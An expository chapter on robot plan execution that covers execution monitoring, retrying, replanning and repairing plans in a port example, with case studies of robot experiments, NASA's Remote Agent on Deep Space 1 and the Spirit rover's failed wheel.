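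- *Unsafe action.* The preconditions of the next action don't hold in every state that the plan is meant to cover.
- *Improbable plan.* RoVLaP carries the covered states forward through the actions taken so far and adds up their probabilities under the latest belief. The total has fallen below θ.
- *Plan exhaustion.* The robot has finished the plan, but the probability that it has reached the goal is still below θ.

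RoVLaP's triggers are probabilistic versions of checking the next action, the remaining plan and the goal. RoVLaP doesn't check whether a better plan has become available. Azran and colleagues emphasise the second trigger because a single odd reading will rarely set it off. The vision-language model's readings have to contradict the belief persistently and with confidence.

Tests on simulated household tasks, such as sorting books and putting away toys, compared RoVLaP with two other systems. All three used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the "direct" system, the model writes a new plan before every action. In the "single-state" system, a classical planner treats the model's answers as the true state and replans when a new picture conflicts with an action's preconditions or effects.

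| Tasks | Measure | Direct | Single-state | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Success | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Simple | First plan valid | 46.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Simple | Planner calls per trial | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Medium | Success | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Medium | First plan valid | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Medium | Planner calls per trial | 15.0 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Hard | Success | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
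| Hard | First plan valid | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Hard | Planner calls per trial | 17.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 |

RoVLaP succeeded most often at every level of difficulty and called its planner least. On medium and hard tasks, its first plan was valid no more often than the single-state system's, so its advantage there must come from what happened after that plan. On hard tasks, RoVLaP succeeded in at least 44% of trials after starting with an invalid plan. The single-state system had a valid first plan in 22% of hard trials but never succeeded. False alarms may have made it abandon good plans, or its movements may have failed, which the simulator also allows.

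The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage is due to the monitor, because RoVLaP's later plans also cover several possible states and Azran and colleagues did not test the monitor with an ordinary planner. The samples look small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. The researchers left out the types of task on which their planning software sometimes hung, and have not yet tried the system on a physical robot.

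They prove that repeated pictures will eventually bring the true state into the set that the plan covers, provided that the state stays fixed and the model favours the right answer by at least some fixed margin whenever a fact is visible. With 20 facts, each visible in half of the pictures, a margin of 70% to 30%, and θ = 0.9, their bound is eight pictures.

A consistent error breaks the second condition. In one of the book-sorting scenes, a radio behind the gripper makes it look as if the robot is holding the book. If the model gives this wrong answer a probability of 0.8 in three pictures in a row, the monitor's belief that the robot is holding the book rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

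The first condition does not hold when something changes partway through a plan, which is when an actor most needs a warning. Suppose five readings of 0.9 have given r1 a strong belief that c1 is on board, and c1 then falls off. With θ = 0.9, the belief drops below the threshold only at the fifth contrary reading of 0.1. If r1 takes one picture per action, it would carry out four more actions before the "improbable plan" trigger activated.

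## Retrying, replanning and repairing a plan

An actor that notices a failure can often recover without changing its model. It keeps its prediction function γ, which predicts one result per action, and continues from the state it has just observed. Ghallab and colleagues give several procedures for this. One reuses part of the old plan, two call the planner for a new plan, and one patches the old plan to fit the new state.

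Two mishaps in the port show how the procedures differ. In the *slip*, container c1 drops out of robot r1's gripper during the take action and stays on the ground at loc1. In the *fall*, which the textbook sets as an exercise, r1 picks up c1 properly but loses it while driving off, so r1 arrives at loc2 while c1 lies at loc1.

### Reusing part of the old plan

*Reactive-Execution* starts with a finished plan and never calls a planner. Like PLANEX, before each action it looks for the shortest final part of the plan that would reach the goal, and performs the first action of that part. It has no stored kernels, so it uses γ to simulate the plan's last action from the observed state, then the last two, and so on up to the whole plan. If none of these reaches the goal, it stops and reports failure, whereas PLANEX would call for a new plan.

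After the slip, only the whole plan still works, so r1 repeats the take action. The retry follows from the search for a usable stretch of the plan, so no separate retry rule is needed. The delivery takes four actions instead of three.

After the fall, no stretch of the old plan works, so Reactive-Execution reports a failure even though the goal can still be reached. If r1 drove back to loc1, the whole old plan would work again, but the plan contains only the drive in the other direction, and the procedure cannot add an action.

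The computation required is modest. For a plan of n actions, the actor simulates at most n(n + 1)/2 actions after each observation, which is 6 for the delivery plan and 5,050 for a plan of 100 actions.

### Calling the planner again

*Run-Lookahead* uses only the first action of each plan. The actor observes the state, calls the planner, performs the first action of the plan it gets back, and starts again. It needs no special treatment for failures because every action begins with a fresh plan. After the fall, the planner returns four actions:

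move(r1, loc2, loc1), take(r1, c1, loc1), move(r1, loc1, loc2), put(r1, c1, loc2)

The delivery then takes six actions and six calls to the planner. Even when nothing goes wrong, it takes three calls, two of which only confirm what the actor already knew. Ghallab and colleagues consider this impractical if the planner is slow and possibly unnecessary if failures are rare. The frequent calls do let the actor take advantage of unexpected opportunities, such as a faster route that has just opened.

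Each new plan also has to build on the progress made under the previous one. If the planner always returns a shortest plan, each action that works as predicted brings the goal one step closer. A planner that returns any plan it finds doesn't guarantee this progress. It could send r1 towards c1, then switch to a plan in which r2 fetches the container, and then switch back.

*Run-Lazy-Lookahead* keeps its plan as long as the plan seems to work. Before each action, a routine called Simulate checks whether the remaining actions would reach the goal from the observed state. The actor calls the planner only if the check fails or the plan has run out. Simulate may simply apply γ or run a more detailed physics simulation. An uneventful delivery takes one planner call and two simulations, and a delivery with one fall takes two planner calls and five simulations.

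The lazy procedure handles the slip less efficiently than Reactive-Execution. It deletes each action from the plan when the actor performs it, so after the slip only the move and put actions remain. Simulate rejects them, and the planner has to find the take action again. The procedure also keeps a working plan after a better one has become available, which is the problem Fritz and McIlraith's monitor addresses.

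Both procedures assume that the world does not change during planning. In a busy port, the state may change before the planner finishes, and the plan may then be useless. The actor can shorten planning by giving the planner a subgoal, such as getting c1 onto r1, or by limiting how far ahead it searches. The video game *Killzone 2* used subgoals. Its planner ran several times per second while the computer-controlled opponents were acting, and it planned only for short-term objectives such as getting to shelter. However, a partial plan may not lead towards the goal.

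### Patching the old plan

An actor may have reasons besides saving computation to keep its old plan. It may have made commitments to other actors, or obtained resources it needs later in the plan. A person working alongside a robot may also be confused if a trivial problem leads to a completely different plan. For such cases, Ghallab and colleagues suggest replacing the planner call in Run-Lazy-Lookahead with a call to a repair procedure.

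Their example, *Incremental-Repair*, keeps as much of the end of the plan as it can. It uses regression to compute the conditions under which the remaining actions would reach the goal, then calls the planner to find actions that bring about those conditions. If the planner finds them, the actor performs the new actions followed by the old ones. Otherwise, the procedure drops the first of the old actions and tries again. Once no old actions are left, it plans from scratch.

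After the slip, the remaining actions are move and put, which need r1 to be at loc1 with c1 on board. The planner finds the action take. After the fall, only put remains, and the planner has to get r1 to loc2 with c1 on board. It finds the drive back, the pickup and the second drive. Both repaired plans match those a planner would find from scratch, but the planner searched for one action instead of three after the slip, and for three instead of four after the fall.

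| Procedure | No mishap | One slip | One fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive-Execution | 3 actions, 1 planner call | 4 actions, 1 planner call | Stops with a failure after 2 actions |
| Run-Lookahead | 3 actions, 3 planner calls | 4 actions, 4 planner calls | 6 actions, 6 planner calls |
| Run-Lazy-Lookahead | 3 actions, 1 planner call | 4 actions, 2 planner calls | 6 actions, 2 planner calls |
| Run-Lazy-Lookahead with Incremental-Repair | 3 actions, 1 planner call | 4 actions, 2 planner calls | 6 actions, 2 planner calls |

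Keeping the old actions can also make a plan much worse. Suppose r1 has just picked up c1. Dock workers then unload c2 from r2, which is at loc2, and use a forklift to move c1 from r1 onto r2. Now r2 only has to set c1 down to achieve the goal. Incremental-Repair instead keeps move and put, which require c1 to be on r1 at loc1. So r2 drives c1 to loc1 and sets it down, and r1 picks it up, drives it to loc2 and sets it down. The repaired plan has five actions when one would have been enough. According to the textbook, the procedure does not guarantee the best repair.

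Repair can also use the reasons for a plan's steps, which a plain list of actions leaves out. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, describes a planner that includes these reasons in its plans. SIPE's replanning module is part of the planner, so it can use the reasons to find which parts of the plan an unexpected event has broken. It then applies one of a general set of replanning actions, which may add new goals to the plan, and calls the planner to achieve them. Like PLANEX, SIPE relies on another program to turn sensor readings into facts.

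### A container that keeps falling

All of these calculations assume a single mishap. Suppose instead that r1 loses c1 with probability q on every loaded drive, regardless of what happened on earlier drives. Each fall adds three actions, because r1 has to drive back, pick up c1 and set off again. The probability of exactly k falls before a successful drive is qᵏ(1 − q), so the average number of falls is q/(1 − q). The expected number of actions is therefore

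3 + 3q/(1 − q) = 3/(1 − q).

Run-Lookahead calls the planner once per action. Run-Lazy-Lookahead calls it once at the start and once after each fall, an average of 1/(1 − q) calls, which is exactly a third as many as Run-Lookahead makes.

| q | Expected falls | Expected actions | Planner calls, Run-Lookahead | Planner calls, Run-Lazy-Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 1.02 |
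| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 300 | 300 | 100 |

Replanning doubles the work at q = 0.5, which may be acceptable for a container. At q = 0.9 the average is 30 actions, and about one delivery in eight takes at least 63. Slips add less work than falls because each slip adds only one action. A gripper that slips half the time needs four actions on average, compared with six for a robot that loses its load on half of its drives.

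At q = 1, Run-Lookahead, Run-Lazy-Lookahead and Incremental-Repair never finish the delivery. After r1 has taken c1, driven to loc2, arrived empty and driven back, all six variables have the values they had in s₀, so the planner returns the same plan and the cycle repeats. Every fall contradicts γ, but these procedures use observations only to update the state, not to correct γ. Simulate doesn't help if it uses γ, because it predicts each time that c1 will stay on board.

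Reactive-Execution avoids this particular loop only because it stops at the first fall. If r1's gripper failed to grip every time, Reactive-Execution would repeat `take` forever.

The actor may be stuck in the loop even though it could achieve the goal. If the fault is in r1's loading platform, r2 can still deliver c1. It would set down c2 at loc2, drive to loc1, pick up c1, drive back and set it down, which takes five actions. But the planner predicts that r1 can finish in four, so it chooses r1 every time.

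Averages over a fleet can hide this problem or be dominated by it. If one robot in a thousand always drops what it carries and the others never do, a typical test will show perfect deliveries, but the expected number of actions across the fleet is infinite.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is a *retry limit*. Suppose the actor gives up on r1 after three loaded drives without a delivery. At q = 1 it stops after eight actions. At q = 0.02 it wrongly gives up on only about eight deliveries per million, since that takes three falls in a row. The limit is harder to set for an unreliable robot that can still do the job. At q = 0.5 the actor gives up on 12.5% of deliveries, and at q = 0.9 on 73%, although r1 would eventually have completed all of them. The actor also has to store the number of attempts separately, since none of the port's six variables records it.

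*Loop detection* checks for repeated states, so it needs no separate limit for each action. A shortest plan never passes through the same state twice, so if the actor observes a state for the second time while following such plans, something did not go as predicted. However, a single fall puts r1 back in s₀, so one repetition shows only that the actor has made no progress so far. A sensible detector would therefore count repetitions before reacting. Detection also depends on how the model describes states. If a modeller adds the robot's battery charge to the port model, no two states will match exactly, and the loop will go undetected.

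Neither remedy is enough for the actor to decide what to do next. For that, it has to *revise its predictions*. It could change γ so that c1 stays at loc1 when r1 is loaded with it and drives away, and the planner would then switch to r2. This is the right response if the platform is broken, but an overreaction if c1 fell by chance, because it rules out r1 permanently.

A more careful actor would estimate q and compare the two robots. After a fall, r1 needs (4 − q)/(1 − q) further actions on average, while r2 needs five if it never drops anything. These are equal at q = 0.25, so the actor should switch to r2 if it thinks r1 loses more than a quarter of its loads. Estimating q after a few falls is harder. Suppose r1 has lost one load in its last 50 drives and now drops c1 several times in a row. If the actor divides all the falls by all the drives, its estimate passes 25% only after 16 straight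 falls. But three in a row would already be extremely unlikely at the old rate, which suggests that something about r1 has changed. An actor that gives recent drives more weight will switch sooner, but it will also give up on more robots that were just unlucky.

*I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, October 2026) describes a robot system that revises what it knows after a single attempt. The robot has to discover hidden properties by touching things, such as whether a mug is movable or a pen has ink. The system's model is deterministic and optimistic, so it predicts that every test will have a good result. If the robot pushed a mug that was stuck to the table and recorded only that it hadn't found the mug to be movable, it would plan the same push again.

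Yuan and Holladay avoid this by giving the model two facts for each property. One records that the robot has tested the mug and the other that the mug is movable. After a failed push, the first fact is true and the second is missing. The push has the precondition that the robot has not yet tested the mug, so the planner cannot choose it again. This breaks the loop at once, but the system assumes that every test gives the right answer. If the gripper slid off a movable mug, the robot would treat the mug as immovable from then on. As a backstop, the system also limits each search for a repair to 120 seconds, planning from scratch to three attempts or 900 seconds in total, and a whole trial to two hours.

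### Repair compared with replanning

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that adapting a plan takes no less work than making a new one in the worst case. In their repair problem, the actor has a new planning problem, an old plan that solves some other problem with the same actions, and a number k. It has to decide whether any plan for the new problem keeps at least k steps of the old one.

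Repair in this sense cannot be easier than planning in general, because when k = 0 the actor doesn't have to keep anything, and the question is whether the new problem has a solution. The general repair problem is PSPACE-complete, as planning is, so the two are equally hard by this measure.

In special cases, however, repairing a plan can be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler constructed a restricted kind of planning problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the same kind of problem, deciding how much of the old plan can be kept is NP-complete, and no polynomial-time method for that is known. The extra difficulty comes from choosing which steps to keep. The result applies when the repair may delete steps and add new ones around or between the rest. They did not find such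 a case for a looser definition that ignores the order of the steps.

An execution error usually changes only a few facts, but Nebel and Koehler proved that repairing a plan remains hard even if the old and new problems differ by a single fact in the goal or the starting state. They also proved that finding the largest reusable part of the old plan is PSPACE-hard, so an actor has no generally fast way to work out what to keep before it starts planning.

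These results concern the hardest problems of each kind, and Nebel and Koehler accept that reuse may still save time in many situations. They advise an actor that only wants to save time to treat the old plan as a source of hints and keep whatever is useful. In their view, an actor should insist on keeping as many steps as possible only if the steps themselves matter, as they do when other actors are relying on them.

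Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, tested repair in practice. They used "stability" to mean how closely a new plan resembles the old one. A common measure is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. After the fall in the port, the actor's remaining plan is the single action put(r1, c1, loc2). The four-action plan keeps that action and adds three, so the difference is 3. The five-action plan with r2 drops it and adds five, so the difference is 6. A dock worker waiting for r1 at loc2 would need no new instructions under the four-action plan.

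Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with a repair method based on LPG, a planner that searches by making local changes. Repair kept plans more stable than replanning did and could also produce them more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a study of planners that break tasks into subtasks, still cites this experiment as its evidence that repair can be faster and less disruptive.

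The experiment is consistent with the worst-case proofs because LPG-based repair does not guarantee keeping as much of the old plan as possible, and that guarantee is what makes repair harder than planning in Nebel and Koehler's special cases. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* later presented the first method that guarantees the smallest possible difference from the old plan. It translates the repair into an ordinary planning problem whose best solution is the plan closest to the old one. In its experiments, this was often more effective than replanning from scratch, so the guarantee is practical on at least some standard problems.

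### Robots that change plans during a task

Recent robot experiments test these ideas on tasks where planning is slow and actions often have unexpected results. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes VINE, a system that adds replanning to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. VINE first builds a tree of possible subgoals, such as pushing a box aside, placing an item in a drawer and closing the drawer. A network trained on successful and failed demonstrations estimates how likely each branch is to succeed, and VINE selects the best one before the robot moves.

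Park and colleagues chose not to stop and replan during the task because this would interrupt the robot's motion. Planning was also slow, taking VINE between 24 and 33 seconds in one test, depending on how many alternatives it considered at each step. Without replanning, however, small errors could accumulate until the robot's situation no longer matched the plan.

As a partial remedy, VINE can use a monitor that measures the variance within each batch of movements. High variance suggests uncertainty about how to continue, so the monitor lowers the score of the current branch and VINE switches to the next best one in the tree. In one run, the robot began to push a box aside, then put it on the table instead after the monitor reacted. In a simulated drawer-packing task with unfamiliar objects, adding the monitor raised the success rate from 67.5% to 74.0%. π₀, the model on which VINE is based,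 succeeded in 57.5% of trials.

VINE replans more narrowly than Run-Lookahead. It switches to a branch it prepared at the start and does not search again from the state it observes, so it can recover only in ways it has already planned. It also reacts to uncertainty rather than to an observed failure, so it may abandon an action that would have worked or continue with one that has failed. Park and colleagues had to calibrate the monitor by hand for the task and report that the extra computation limits its use in real time.

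The gain of 6.5 percentage points could be due to chance, because even with 200 trials for each version it would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. Training on failed demonstrations had a larger effect in the same task. A version of VINE that searched a tree but had learned only from successes reached 52.5%, 15 points below the full system without replanning.

Yuan and Holladay's system is closer to Incremental-Repair. Before each action, it updates the state and removes from the plan every action that can no longer work. If the next remaining action isn't possible yet, the system calls the planner to find a short "bridge" to a state in which that action can start. If the planner can't find one, the system tries to bridge to the action after that, and so on. It plans from scratch only if every attempt fails. Unlike Incremental-Repair, it can drop actions from the middle of a plan.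 If a mug turns out to be stuck, for example, the system removes the steps for picking up and placing the mug but keeps the steps for the next object.

They compared this system with one that planned from scratch after every mismatch. Both had the same actions, monitoring and rules for updating the state. In simulation, each system attempted four kinds of task at two levels of difficulty, with 20 trials per setting. The robot had to move all the movable objects onto a mat, sort pens by whether they had ink, store objects in drawers that might be locked, or put containers on a mat after emptying any that were full. The hard versions gave these results, with times averaged over the trials in which both systems succeeded:

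| Hard task | System | Successes out of 20 | Planning time during the task | Total time | Actions performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movable objects | Reuse | 20 | 54 s | 508 s | 33.8 |
| Movable objects | From scratch | 18 | 527 s | 903 s | 29.6 |
| Pens | Reuse | 19 | 14 s | 177 s | 39.2 |
| Pens | From scratch | 20 | 99 s | 271 s | 39.0 |
| Drawers | Reuse | 17 | 100 s | 410 s | 23.1 |
| Drawers | From scratch | 16 | 235 s | 549 s | 20.2 |
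| Containers | Reuse | 19 | 22 s | 128 s | 36.1 |
| Containers | From scratch | 13 | 237 s | 367 s | 37.7 |

Reusing the old plan cut planning time during the task by 57% to 91%. The repaired plans were sometimes longer, as expected, since the method uses the first bridge it finds. With the movable objects, the robot performed about four more actions per trial, which added 14 seconds of movement but saved nearly eight minutes of planning. Planning from scratch might be better for a robot that moves slowly and plans quickly.

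The evidence that reuse makes success more likely is weaker. Over all eight settings, the system with reuse completed 152 of 160 trials and the system without it completed 145. Almost all of the difference comes from the hard container task, without which the totals are 133 and 132 out of 140. For both systems, a trial could count as a success even if the robot had dropped part of the goal, such as moving a mug that turned out to be stuck.

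Reuse was slower overall in one of the eight settings, the easy drawer task, by 35 seconds. About 24 of those came from the initial planning, which both systems do in the same way, so much of the gap is probably noise. In its 152 successful trials, the system that reuses plans fell back on planning from scratch only 14 times, mostly when little of the old plan was left and there were few places to rejoin it.

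Yuan and Holladay also tested two mishaps that their model did not include. In one set of ten trials, they moved an object to a random place while the robot was working, as another agent might. In another set, some of the robot's attempts to pick something up failed. The robot completed all ten trials in both sets, although a system with a 75% success rate would also complete ten in a row about one time in eighteen. Replanning with an unchanged model could handle both mishaps because the moved object stayed within reach and the gripper usually worked if the robot tried often enough. The trials did not include a gripper that fails every time.

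## Recovering when the actor's own hardware has failed

Suppose robot r1 picks up container c1 at loc1 and its wheels then fail permanently. The port is now in state s₁, with c1 on r1. The actor orders move(r1, loc1, loc2), but r1 doesn't move, and the actor observes s₁ again. The shortest plan from s₁ is to move and then put, so the planner returns those two actions after every failed attempt. As with the container that fell on every drive, replanning alone can't end the loop while γ stays the same.

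The actor has to change the model. More observations of the port won't help, because its six variables describe only where things are and which robots are loaded.

### Putting the fault into the model

One way is to add a variable, wheels(r), that is true when robot r can drive, and to make it a precondition of move:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| move(r, l, m): robot r drives from l to m | loc(r) = l, wheels(r) = true | loc(r) ← m |

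When the actor learns of the fault, it sets wheels(r1) to false. The action move(r1, loc1, loc2) is then inapplicable, so the planner has to look for a plan that doesn't use it. Alternatively, the actor can delete r1's two move actions from the model.

Both changes lead to the same plans while r1 is broken. The actor can delete any action that keeps failing, even if nobody anticipated the fault. Adding a variable works only if a modeller has thought of wheels in advance, and one variable per robot raises the number of combinations from 256 to 1,024. However, the variable lets the modeller add a repair action that sets wheels(r1) back to true. It also helps execution monitoring, because regression adds wheels(r1) = true to the conditions for any plan in which r1 still has to drive.

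The model now describes r1's current condition, but it is still deterministic, and neither change makes it predict faults. No action has a broken wheel among its effects, so γ predicts that a robot's working wheels will never break.

The new plan has to get c1 to loc2 without moving r1. Robot r1 therefore has to put c1 down at loc1, and only r2 can carry it from there. To take c1, r2 has to be at loc1 and empty, so it must set down c2 and drive over. It then takes c1, drives back and puts it down. That makes six actions, and the actor can't leave out any of them:

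| Action | loc(r2) | pos(c1) | pos(c2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, before the plan | loc2 | r1 | r2 |
| put(r1, c1, loc1) | loc2 | loc1 | r2 |
| put(r2, c2, loc2) | loc2 | loc1 | loc2 |
| move(r2, loc2, loc1) | loc1 | loc1 | loc2 |
| take(r2, c1, loc1) | loc1 | r2 | loc2 |
| move(r2, loc1, loc2) | loc2 | r2 | loc2 |
| put(r2, c1, loc2) | loc2 | loc2 | loc2 |

There are six plans of this length. Robot r1 can put c1 down at any point before r2 takes it, and r2 can leave c2 at either location because the goal doesn't mention c2.

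### Finding out which part has failed

Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003) point out in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* that a robot can generally observe only the symptoms of a failure. If it gets stuck, its wheels may be faulty, but a person may also be in the way, someone may have closed a door, there may be a bump in the floor, or the robot may be wrong about where it is. Fichtner et al. therefore have the robot look for an explanation after it detects a failure and before it tries to recover.

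*Consistency-based diagnosis* is one method for this step. The actor has a small model of each component in each of its modes, such as "working" or "stuck". A combination of modes is a possible diagnosis if its predictions don't contradict the observations.

For example, suppose r1 has a drive motor and a sensor that counts wheel turns. If the sensor counts no turns for one second, a controller cuts the motor's power, so r1 stays at loc1 whether the motor or the sensor is faulty. The actor orders r1 to drive, and the count stays at zero. The last column of the table shows what a camera at loc1 would record if the actor powered the motor for another second.

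| Motor | Sensor | Predicted count | Possible diagnosis? | Predicted camera picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Above zero | No | Wheels turn |
| Dead | Works | Zero | Yes | Wheels stay still |
| Works | Stuck at zero | Zero | Yes | Wheels turn |
| Dead | Stuck at zero | Zero | Yes | Wheels stay still |

The zero count rules out only the diagnosis in the first row. The actor would learn nothing new by repeating the drive without the camera, because the count would be zero again under all three remaining diagnoses. A useful test is an action whose result depends on which diagnosis is correct, such as filming the wheels. If the wheels stay still, the motor has failed. If they turn, the sensor is faulty, and r1 can still deliver c1 if it has another way to measure its position.

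If the motor has failed, the sensor might be faulty too. If each part fails independently one time in a thousand, a failed motor with a working sensor is 999 times as likely as both failing. The actor doesn't need to find out whether the sensor has failed, since r2 has to fetch c1 either way.

*Explainable Robotic Plan Execution Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Coruhlu, 2021) describes a method that similarly favours simple explanations. It looks for the smallest set of broken robot parts that would explain what went wrong, and chooses the most probable set of that size. The planner then avoids those parts. Because the simplest explanation can be wrong, the method reconsiders earlier diagnoses when new observations come in, so the robot can go back to using a part wrongly diagnosed as broken.

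### From a retry to a call for help

Diagnosis and a changed model belong to a longer sequence of measures, each of which usually gives up more than the one before it:

| Measure | Example in the port |
|---|---|
| Retry a limited number of times | r1 tries to drive again |
| Diagnose the fault | The camera films r1's wheels |
| Update the model | The actor sets wheels(r1) to false |
| Use a redundant part or another actor | r2 fetches c1 |
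| Reduce the goal | If r2 is also out of service, r1 puts c1 down at loc1 for a later collection |
| Stop safely and call for help | r1 cuts the power to its motor and alerts a dock worker |

The right number of retries depends on how often they work and how many actions the alternative takes. Suppose one failed drive in ten has a permanent cause, and the rest have a temporary cause, such as a stone under a wheel, which each retry has a 50% chance of clearing. If a retry succeeds, only the put action remains, so the delivery takes two actions, compared with six if r2 takes over. If a retry succeeds with probability p, trying once more before switching to r2 takes 1 + p + 6(1 − p) actions on average. This is less than six when p is above 20%.

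The first retry has a 45% chance of success. Each failure is further evidence that the fault is permanent, so the chance falls to 41%, 35%, 26% and then 18% on later retries. The actor should therefore retry four times and then switch to r2, which takes 3.9 actions on average. If the actor first ran a one-action test that always revealed whether the fault was permanent, the average would rise to 4.3. When retries take few actions, they can thus be worth making before any diagnosis.

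The order changes if a retry could do harm. For example, an actor shouldn't keep powering an overheating motor, and it may need to stop before it does anything else.

A reduced goal can also leave part of the work to a person. If r1's gripper jams shut around c1 while its wheels still work, neither robot can set c1 down, but r1 can carry it to loc2, where a dock worker can free it.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

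In May 1999, NASA tested most of these measures on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October to try out new technology. The software, Remote Agent, had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program named Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how these parts worked together.

Livingstone used consistency-based diagnosis. Its model included 12 power switches with seven modes each, and 12 switch sensors with four modes each. Those components alone allow about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ combinations, so Livingstone searched for the most likely consistent combination instead of checking them all. The developers left out distinctions that would not affect the response. For example, the model used a single "stuck" mode whether a switch's driver had failed or a high current had welded the switch shut. Most components also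 had an "unknown" mode, consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could attribute an unforeseen failure to a component.

Remote Agent first tried to recover without changing its plan. If the executive switched on the camera but the sensor readings didn't show that it was on, Livingstone identified the most likely fault and used the same model to find the least demanding remedy, such as resending the command, resetting a device or switching to a redundant system. The plans included slack time, so a quick recovery didn't disrupt them.

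If every remedy failed, Livingstone declared the device unusable. The executive then abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into standby mode and asked for a new plan. Going into standby first made sense because a plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. The planner's model included the health of devices such as the camera, much like wheels(r) in the port. The planner looked for a plan that achieved the goals as well as the degraded spacecraft allowed.

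Fixing one fault could also cause another problem. The engine and the solar panels could be turned separately, but they communicated with the main computer through the same electronics board. Restarting the board to fix the engine's connection would also have interrupted control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues concluded that a recovery system has to account for everything the current plan needs, not only the faulty device.

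The engineers couldn't rely on real faults occurring during the test, so they simulated four by feeding Remote Agent false readings. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) lists the results:

| Simulated fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch sticks in the "on" position | After several failed attempts to switch the camera off, Remote Agent made a new plan that left it on and allowed for the power it used |
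| An electronics unit fails | Remote Agent reset the unit |
| A sensor fails | Remote Agent blamed the sensor and not the device it was measuring |
| A thruster sticks in the "off" position | Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters |

In the last case, Livingstone could determine only that one of two thruster valves had stuck closed. It didn't need to identify which one, because the same change of thrusters worked for either fault.

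Remote Agent handled the camera fault that occurred on 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop firing. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traced this to a deadlock in the executive. Two of its threads, parts of a program that run side by side, were each waiting for a signal from the other.

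The deadlock arose from a brief gap between two steps. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain it in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* through an error of the same form that they had found in another part of the executive in 1997. A thread checks whether anything has changed, finds that nothing has, and goes to sleep until the next signal. If the signal arrives after the check but before the thread is asleep, the thread misses it. The remedy is to make the check and the wait a *critical section*, which no other thread can interrupt.

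This timing had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on the ground. The 1997 search used a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software, so it didn't need the timing to occur by chance. It found five errors. Building the simplified version took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took one week. But the search covered only some of the executive's code, and the gap that caused the failure was in another part.

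Remote Agent could not recover from the deadlock on its own. Livingstone modeled spacecraft hardware, and the blocked executive was the program that had to request and carry out any recovery. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, said in JPL's press release that Remote Agent had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. The technical reports attribute more of the diagnosis to engineers, who used low-level commands to gather information from the executive, stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon.

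They also wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. The team instead took about ten hours overnight to prepare a new six-hour run in which the deadlock was unlikely to recur. On 21 May, Remote Agent handled the other three simulated faults. During the run, a message about the ion engine was lost between two programs, so Remote Agent had a wrong belief about the engine's state. The mistake happened to be harmless. Repeating such messages at regular intervals would have prevented it, but the team had considered this unnecessary for an experiment.

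Bernard and colleagues report that the Remote Agent experiment met all its objectives. It shows that diagnosis and replanning can work together on a real spacecraft when the models include the fault. The models included all four simulated faults because the engineers had chosen them in advance. The two unplanned failures were in software that Livingstone's models didn't cover, and Remote Agent corrected neither.

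### Spirit's right-front wheel

When a wheel motor failed on the Mars rover Spirit, engineers on Earth diagnosed the fault and replanned. The motor, on the right-front wheel of six, had been drawing too much current since mid-2004. Driving backwards had spread the lubricant and fixed the problem for a while, according to *Spirit loses use of one wheel* (2006). During a turn on 13 March 2006, the motor drew more current than normal and then none, according to SpaceDaily's *Spirit Team Facing Critical Decision As Martian Winter Approaches*.

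The wheel was drawing no power, so the engineers suspected a broken wire or a faulty motor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Rover Labors Toward Hill, Winter Sun* (2006). As with the thruster valves, they didn't need to know which it was, because they couldn't repair either from Earth. NASA's *Daily Update* (2006) reports that a second test at a different temperature again indicated an open circuit. SpaceDaily's *Spirit Team Gives Up On Front Wheel* (2006) reports that the controllers then judged the fault permanent and stopped using the motor.

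Spirit had no spare wheel, but it could drive backwards on the other five and drag the broken one. The engineers experimented with test equipment at JPL to learn how a five-wheeled rover behaves. They had little time because the Martian winter was approaching, and Spirit needed to reach a slope that faced the sun to keep its solar panels working. The intended slope was on McCool Hill, about 120 metres away when the wheel failed, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Exploration Rover Spirit Status* (2006).

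Progress was slow. One drive in late March ended after four metres because the wheels were slipping by 61%, and most of that distance came from turning. The team began to study alternative routes to north-tilted slopes. Spirit needed sunlight, so any slope with that tilt would do.

The rover survived the winter, but the dragging wheel still hampered it. In January 2009, a drive ended after about 30 centimetres, apparently because the wheel hit a partly buried rock, according to NASA's *Impediment to Spirit Drive on Sol 1806*.

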